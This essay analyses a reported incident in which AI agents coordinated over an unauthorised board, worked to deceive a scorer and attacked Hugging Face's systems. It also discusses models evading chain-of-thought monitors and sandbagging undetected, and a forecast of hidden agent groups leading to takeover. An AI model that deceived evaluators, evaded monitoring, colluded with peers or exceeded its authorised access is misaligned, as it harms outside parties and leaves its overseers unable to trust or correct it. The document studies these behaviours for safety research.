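*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to scoring faithfulness by whether the hint appears in the text. A model could mention the professor without being swayed. Its chain of thought could also be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the hint might lead the model to give one fact more weight, and the model might then accurately describe its reasoning from that fact. The study used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to the far larger models in the July incident.

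Models trained to reason at length seem to do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But that comparison used only one type of hint, which invites the model to agree with someone, and one set of exam-style questions.

Other agents' messages on the board played the same role as the professor. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face soon after the discovery appeared on the board. An agent might have written only that it wanted the scorer's source code, even if it would not have tried to get it this way without seeing so many others do so. The analysis agent would then have tagged the agent's interest in the scorer and missed the influence of the others. The table has no row for following other agents' example, although one agent gave "peers doing it" as part of its reason for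 continuing. The tally therefore can't be used to estimate how much that influence contributed.

### Why the text is informative even if incomplete

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that reasoning text is incomplete, citing several studies, including Chen and colleagues (2025). They also note that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions, which differ greatly from multi-day runs with tools. But they give two reasons to expect the text to be useful.

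Models need a chain of thought for hard tasks. A Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, processes each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back. Reasoning with enough sequential steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, people can by default understand the chain of thought.

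Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable, since a model might stop writing out its reasoning if it learned that someone was monitoring it.

Training also affects how candid a model's written reasoning is. When developers reward only the final result, a model has little incentive to make its reasoning look good. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The July agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a sweep found no evidence that any of them had manipulated their reasoning to fool it. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Some pressure on the reasoning may remain, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. Training a model to give pleasing answers can therefore also change how it reasons.

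The argument from working memory applies better to plans than to motives. An agent that has to find a volunteer, check the volunteer's budget and combine files from several peers must keep track of many intermediate results, and will probably write them down. But agreeing to a peer's request may take no written reasoning, so the chains of thought are stronger evidence of how the agents organised an experiment than of why they agreed to take part.

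Measuring completeness directly is difficult. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score reasoning text for legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. These scores are easy to obtain, but they would not establish an agent's motive. A volunteer that writes "I cannot pass anyway, and this would help hundreds of others" has given a sufficient argument for volunteering, so the text could score well on coverage even if the agent would have volunteered for anything a coordinator asked.

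### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The most recent measurements suggest that reasoning text is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors.

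Forkast, a news site, reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on control over the chain of thought, for outputs of the same length. It also reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the cases it should have caught.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But monitorability was also lower in OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong essay. In another passage, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI says that merely telling Astra about a monitor can make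 it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring had no good substitute, The Stack reported.

A less revealing chain of thought makes good behaviour harder to verify. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, some of that difference could be due to reasoning missing from Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

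Astra's design may also weaken the argument from working memory. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can take more steps before it has to write anything down. The experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning no longer appeared as text.

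These figures don't measure the faithfulness of the July transcripts. Sol, which OpenAI used as the more monitorable comparison, made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI has not published comparable results for the research model behind the rest. Monitorability, as OpenAI uses the term, also concerns whether reasoning reveals misbehaviour. The July agents' reasoning plainly did, but that doesn't establish why they misbehaved. If a similar incident involved agents as guarded as Astra can be, investigators might have much less text from which to infer motives.

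### What "collective" and "altruistic" mean in the transcripts

Even a faithful chain of thought needs interpretation. The agents gave several ordinary words special meanings, which their behaviour helps to establish. The meaning of "poisoned" is well supported, because agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags and recruiters used the word to argue that a volunteer had nothing to lose.

The meaning of "collective" is less clear. In some messages, agents used it just to address everyone on the board. The agent that wrote "We should obey collective" apparently meant a group with authority over it, but the request had come from particular agents, and the passage shows no group decision. A person who used the word might mean an organisation whose members owe one another something. Before attributing that idea to the agent, an observer would want to see it distinguish the group's decisions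 from a single coordinator's demands, for instance by refusing an order that the others had not approved.

A more basic problem with "altruistic" is that the investigators, not the agent, may have chosen the word. In the passages Wijk and colleagues published, it appears only in paraphrases. Their report also includes what appears to be the same passage twice, once with "our peers" and once with "my peers". That difference could matter to someone looking for signs of a shared intention, but it may come entirely from the paraphrasing.

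The content of that passage is more useful than its vocabulary. The agent expected its test to help others and knew that it would not see the results. This is altruism in the minimal sense of helping without expecting a benefit, but in people the word usually also implies concern for others' welfare, which the passage does not establish. The same caution applies to the agent that consulted its "gut", since it has no gut and may have used the word only to introduce an argument for keeping its budget.

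### What the reasoning adds to the actions

From the actions alone, a run that ended during a risky test could look like an accident. The agent's reasoning can show that it knew the danger and had accepted a request to go ahead. Reasoning can also make a sacrifice look smaller, by showing that the volunteer expected to fail anyway. Without the reasoning about the vetoed email, an observer would see a request, an objection and no email, but wouldn't know that the sender had shared the concern from the start.

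An agent's stated reasoning is most useful for showing what it believed and which options it considered. It is less useful for deciding whether a volunteer acted out of concern for other agents, obedience to a coordinator or a trained habit of collaborating, because a volunteer could write nearly the same text in each case. None of the published passages shows an agent knowingly giving up a good chance of passing to help the others.

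## Rival explanations of the cooperation and the tests that would separate them

Agents on the July message board handed over research, obeyed holds and sometimes risked their own tasks when others asked. At least six explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about what the agents would have done with other tasks, other partners or no message board.

### Six explanations

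Copies of one model in the same situation may simply do the same things. If that explains the cooperation, each agent would have behaved much the same without the others, and separate groups should keep inventing the same devices. Some of this did happen. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others were already exchanging messages elsewhere, and two agents seem to have invented mailboxes separately. But an agent that drops a plan because of a veto is reacting to a particular message, which similarity alone can't explain.

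Another possibility is that each agent was pursuing its own task and cooperated because that seemed the best way to pass. The May note asking for a missing file fits this explanation well, because its writer needed the file for its own task. According to OpenAI's technical report, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file a day later. OpenAI illustrated the messages that agents exchanged during training with an invented example, in which an agent posts the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Wijk and colleagues found that, in July, agents still preferred work that would help with their own tasks, although they also did a lot of other work.

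This explanation predicts that an agent will stop helping once it has nothing to gain, but it is often hard to tell when that is. One agent considered looking for bugs on another's behalf and wrote, "But our task doesn't benefit. Yet collective may yield generic route". Wijk and colleagues list what seems to be a paraphrase of this passage among their examples of agents wanting to help. But a generic route past the scorer would have helped this agent too, so the passage also fits an agent that was indirectly pursuing its own task.

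The agents may also have treated their peers' messages as instructions. Developers train models to follow written instructions, and a model may not reliably distinguish its operator's orders from a stranger's. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility, and they describe an agent that decided it could explore some login details because the board had not prohibited it. OpenAI reports that another agent paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and that a peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If agents treat messages as orders, they should comply with a firmly worded request regardless of who benefits. But agents on the board also put off tests they had promised to run and ignored requests to pause. Most of those that joined the attack in its busiest hour seem to have done so without an assignment.

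Agents may have carried over a habit from training on authorised teamwork. An OpenAI researcher suggested this to the investigators, but the question was outside their scope. OpenAI itself believes that unauthorised communication started when models applied what they had learned in this training to other settings. Using its monitors, the company also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

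Direct reward could also explain that increase. An agent that got a useful answer from a peer may have scored higher, in which case training would have rewarded the unauthorised messages. The behaviour might then have started through generalisation and spread because it was rewarded. Either way, models with more of the relevant training should be quicker to look for partners, even on tasks where partners don't help.

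Models also learn from human writing, in which teams have owners, deadlines and members who make sacrifices. An agent that finds a board full of urgent messages may continue in the same style. When one agent discovered the board, it reasoned that it urgently needed to join the current team. A model that writes like a loyal colleague may also act like one. If the agents cooperated because they were imitating human team talk, they should use such language even where nobody is coordinating, and plainer wording should make them less cooperative.

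Finally, the agents may have been disposed to favour their peers, giving some weight to other agents' success for its own sake. If so, they should help even when they have nothing to gain and nobody has asked, and they should help peers more than others with the same need. Some of the agents' reasoning fits this explanation. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent doubted that another's success would improve its own score but thought that helping would be altruistic and that it had budget to spare. Another thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery from agents with their own tasks and deadlines. But a third was willing to help partly for the intellectual value, and much of the help took very little effort.

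Several of these explanations can be true at once, because some concern the origin of a behaviour and others its purpose. Agents might have learned to cooperate from training on teamwork, for example, and do so in order to complete a task. The same training might also have taught them to treat one another's messages as instructions, or to favour their peers.

### Which explanations leave room for shared intention

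Bratman's conditions do not require the parties' intentions to have a particular origin, or the parties to share an ultimate goal. Agents that learned teamwork in training could form joint plans, just as people who learned it at school do. Agents that each wanted only to pass could share a plan for getting past the scorer. Agents that favour their peers could also share a plan, or they might help whichever peers they come across without a shared plan.

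If the agents cooperated only because they were similar, they would not have been adjusting to one another, and so would have had no shared intention. Pure obedience is almost as hard to reconcile with shared intention, because an agent that carries out every message as an order has no commitment to a plan, and so no reason to object to an order that would ruin it.

An agent that imitates teamwork only by borrowing a team's vocabulary doesn't share an intention with the others. If it also keeps its promises and helps repair plans that have gone wrong, it meets much of Bratman's account of shared intention, wherever it learned to do so.

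### Why 90% of agents joining proves less than it seems to

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% took part in the attack. They may have been acting together as a group, but the participation rate alone does not show this.

Suppose each agent would have joined with probability 0.9 whatever the others did. The expected number is then 533 × 0.9, or about 480 agents, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 14. Suppose instead that only 20% would have joined on their own, and that 87.5% of the rest joined because others had. The expected share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9, which is again about 480 agents.

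The total therefore can't show whether the agents chose independently or influenced one another, but repeating the incident under the same conditions could. If agents choose independently, the share should stay within about three percentage points of 90% in nearly every repetition. If they follow one another, the share might be near 20% in one repetition and near 95% in another, depending on what the first few agents happened to do. The incident happened only once, so nobody knows how much the share would vary.

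The timing is more informative. About 20% of the agents were taking part until one confirmed and posted a discovery early on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues found that participation then climbed steeply from about 06:00.

This pattern doesn't fit agents arriving at the same idea separately and at a steady pace. If 20% of the remaining agents had joined each day, reaching 90% participation would have taken more than ten days (ln 0.1 / ln 0.8 ≈ 10.3). New arrivals can't explain the jump either, because all 533 agents were already on the board.

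The post, written by an agent, probably influenced the agents that read it, but the jump does not show how. Each reader may have judged for itself that Hugging Face had become a promising place to look for information about the scorer, and would have gone there even if nobody else had. Similarly, drivers may leave a motorway after a radio report of a crash without following one another. Alternatively, agents may have reacted to each other's decisions, joining because they saw others join or because others asked them to.

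Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents to build a database that links messages to the agents that read them and rates, from 1 to 5, how much each reader changed what it was doing. An analyst could use it to check whether agents joined after reading about the discovery or only after seeing many others at work. The answer would still be uncertain, because every agent that joined could also contribute tools and results that made joining more useful for the next agent.

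### Tests aimed at motive

An experimenter could set up harmless tasks on a sealed network, make some impossible, and see what agents do. Each of the following designs removes or changes one thing the July agents had.

#### With and without a channel

The most basic test is to give comparable agents the same tasks and budgets but let only some of them find a message board. If the agents without a board try the same unusual approaches as often as those with one, the agents' similarity explains those approaches.

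A useful addition is a frozen board, which shows messages from an earlier run but has no agents behind it to reply. Agents that read it get the same information as the others but can't negotiate, make promises or put pressure on anyone. If they change course as readily as the others, information matters more than interaction.

The experimenter would need many separate boards, because agents on the same board influence one another. A thousand agents on one board are statistically closer to one observation than to a thousand. Twenty boards with 50 agents each would use the same number of agents and show how much groups differ.

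#### The same message from different senders

In one test, an agent partway through its task receives a request, such as to stop and check a file. The wording stays the same across trials, but the sender is labelled as a copy of the same model, a different model or a human who isn't the agent's operator. If agents favour peers, they should help the copy more often than the human. If they treat messages as instructions, they should respond most to whichever sender seems to have authority.

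Detecting a difference between helping 50% and 60% of the time would take about 390 agents for each label, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of finding a real difference. A difference between 50% and 70% would take only about 90. The experimenter should also tell the agents how reliable each sender has been, since an agent might prefer a copy's advice only because it expects the copy to be competent.

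A second version would keep the sender the same and change the wording. "The team needs you to check this file" and "Please check this file" contain the same request, so a large difference in response would suggest that team language itself has an effect.

#### Helping with nothing to gain

In the July incident, an agent that helped another could usually expect something in return. An experimenter could remove that expectation by telling the agent that it has already passed, that its score cannot change and that it will never meet the other agent again. The agent would then come across a peer's unsolved problem, with or without a request for help. If it spent its remaining budget on the problem without being asked, neither working on its own task nor obedience would explain the help well, but a trained habit of teamwork still would.

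To study sacrifice, the experimenter would use agents that have not passed yet and vary how much helping others lowers their own chance of passing. For example, an agent with a 60% chance could save ten others by lowering that chance by 5, 20 or 50 percentage points. The larger losses matter most, because there is almost no evidence about them from July.

#### Mixed models

If agents help copies of their own model more than they help other models, they might prefer their own kind. They might also understand copies better, since copies seem to make sense of each other's terse messages unusually well. Having a program rewrite all messages in the same plain style would reduce this difference in understanding and also make it harder for agents to guess who wrote each message.

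Agents from both the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol used the July board, so OpenAI could check whether the research model's agents answered requests from GPT-5.6 Sol as often as requests from copies of themselves. The test would be weak because the two models come from the same developer and may have had similar training.

#### Replay from a saved state

The most direct way to test whether a message changed an agent's decision is to restore the agent to the moment before it read the message. Suppose an experimenter restarts one agent from that point 50 times with the discovery posted on the board and 50 times without it. If the agent joins the attack 45 times with the post and 10 times without it, the post raised its probability of joining from 20% to 90%. The same method works for a recruiter's plea or a veto. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they put new sentences into the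 notes of pricing agents.

In July, container resets accidentally created something like a test. When a container reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. An analyst could compare what such agents did before and after a reset, but resets also tended to erase the earlier activity from the transcripts, and the board had changed in the meantime.

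#### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result that each explanation would lead us to expect if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Same request, different sender | Helping with nothing to gain | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same situation | The request makes no difference | No response to a peer's need | Each model behaves as it would alone |
| Own task | The sender matters only if some are more reliable or useful | No help | Help goes to whoever can return it |
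| Messages as instructions | More response to apparent authority | Help only on request | Which model is asking makes little difference |
| Habit from teamwork training | More response to senders that look like teammates | Help in settings that resemble training | Models with such training help more |
| Imitation of team talk | Wording matters more than the sender | Help if the messages sound like a team's | Any model may pick up the language |
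| Favouring peers | More help for agents than for humans | Help even without a request | More help for copies, if only copies count as peers |

No single test separates all six explanations. For example, if an agent helps another that can offer nothing in return, that is consistent with both a habit of teamwork and a preference for peers. An experimenter would have to vary the training as well to tell those two apart.

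### What is still possible without the research model

Neither OpenAI nor outsiders can run these tests for now, because even OpenAI's researchers can no longer use the research model. OpenAI describes the model's weights as quarantined, which suggests that the company still has them and could later run all of the tests itself or let outsiders run them under secure conditions.

Outsiders can run most of these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, or on other models. Tests that change the sender's label, or that give agents a chance to help when they have nothing to gain, would be cheap. Tests with many boards and long runs would cost much more, because the agents most involved in July had very large budgets. Results from Sol also might not apply to the research model behind most of the attack.

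An exact replay of July is the least practical test because it would require the research model, the state of each container and the contents of the board at the right moment. In a new experiment on another model, the experimenter can save all of this from the start.

To test the training explanation, a developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they practise teamwork, then compare how often each looks for unauthorised partners. OpenAI could also test saved versions from different stages of the research model's training, if it kept them. Academic groups could try the two-version experiment on a small open model. A positive result would show that practising teamwork can lead a model to look for unauthorised partners, but not that this caused the July incident.

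Analyses of the existing transcripts don't need the model at all, only OpenAI's permission.

### Lessons from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They saw a risk of the same mistakes in AI research, which makes tests that separate rival explanations necessary.

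In one anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She could have been inventing a name for the swan or naming two things in front of her. To decide, one would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied films of the sessions and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

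The July volunteer whose reasoning repeated its recruiter's argument presents much the same problem, as do the most striking passages about sacrifice, which analysis agents picked out. Descriptions of the incident can add to the difficulty. Axios put the risky tests under the heading "They sacrificed their own", which suggests that a collective decided to give up some of its members. In the record, particular agents persuaded others, some of which hesitated.

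The good replies to this criticism, at least as it applies to July, defend the claim that the agents coordinated, but without controls, several explanations of why they did so remain possible. Investigators traced messages to their writers and readers, so they have far more than isolated anecdotes. A single case is also enough to show that something can happen, which is often what matters for safety. And the investigators had no means of running the missing controls.

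### Protecting peers

In 2026, researchers began to study "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to stop another model from being shut down or deleted. To support the idea that models favour their peers, an experiment has to show that the model protects the other model because it is a peer. The model might instead be treating deletion as a harmful step that nobody has properly approved, or continuing a familiar story in which machines resist being switched off.

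A good control would replace the peer with something else valuable, such as a database that took years to compile. If the model protects the database just as often, its behaviour may reflect general caution about destroying things. Another control would leave out any description of the model's relationship with the peer, because that description can cue loyalty.

The July incident is poor evidence for peer-preservation. Recruiters regularly urged other agents to end their own runs to gain information, which is close to the opposite. Agents did worry when a volunteer fell silent, and they warned others not to repeat the test, but they might have done so to avoid losing useful helpers. If these agents favoured anything beyond their own tasks, it may have been the group's success more than its members' survival.

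### Cotra's interpretation and a simpler one

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has a more alarming personal interpretation of the incident. She thinks it was more than halfway along a path from the cheating known six months earlier to AIs taking control of the company that develops them, and then to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and duration of their projects, and their efforts to deceive the scorer. She also stresses that agents took risks for one another and were eager to help the group when this did nothing for their own tasks.

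Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. That group could then recruit later models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She acknowledges that the July agents made little effort to hide from people.

A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". This explanation accounts for the direction of most of their work, including the search for information about the scorer that led them to Hugging Face.

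Self-interest doesn't explain as well why some agents kept working for others when they expected to gain nothing. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started looking for ways to be useful to the collective. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". But an agent can lose sight of its original task without adopting a new goal, just as a person can spend a whole day improving their tools.

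The disagreement is mainly about whether the agents' goals would outlast their tasks. An agent that cooperates only to pass should stop once it has passed or can leave without penalty. The hidden group Cotra describes would need agents that keep cooperating after that. The test of whether agents help when they have nothing to gain is therefore the most relevant one here too.

Her forecast doesn't depend entirely on altruism. Agents that only wanted to pass still handed unfinished projects to successors and recruited newcomers, and a hidden group could grow the same way if it seemed to help each new agent with its task. But "more than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a scale on which to place either the incident or a takeover. The July agents worked hard to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and it is uncertain how well they would have done against people looking for them.

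### Responsibility and risk without an answer about intent

Assessing what OpenAI should have done doesn't require knowing which explanation of the agents' behaviour is right. The company chose the tasks, the budgets, the reduced safeguards and the shared package store, and it is answerable for those choices whether or not the agents had a plan. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know how significant this was. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

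Risk also depends on what agents do, how often they do it and how much harm results. If one group in fifty with access to a shared channel attacks an outside company, that rate is equally worrying whether the agents are loyal or obedient. Separating their environments and monitoring their messages would reduce the danger under any of the six explanations, but would not reduce any harm that each copy would do alone.

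The agents' motive matters more when choosing other remedies. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. If they cooperated only to pass, letting them report a task as impossible without penalty should remove much of their reason to look for partners. If they treated messages as orders, training them to distrust instructions from peers would help more. But if they favoured their peers, an agent that could leave without penalty might still stay to help the others.
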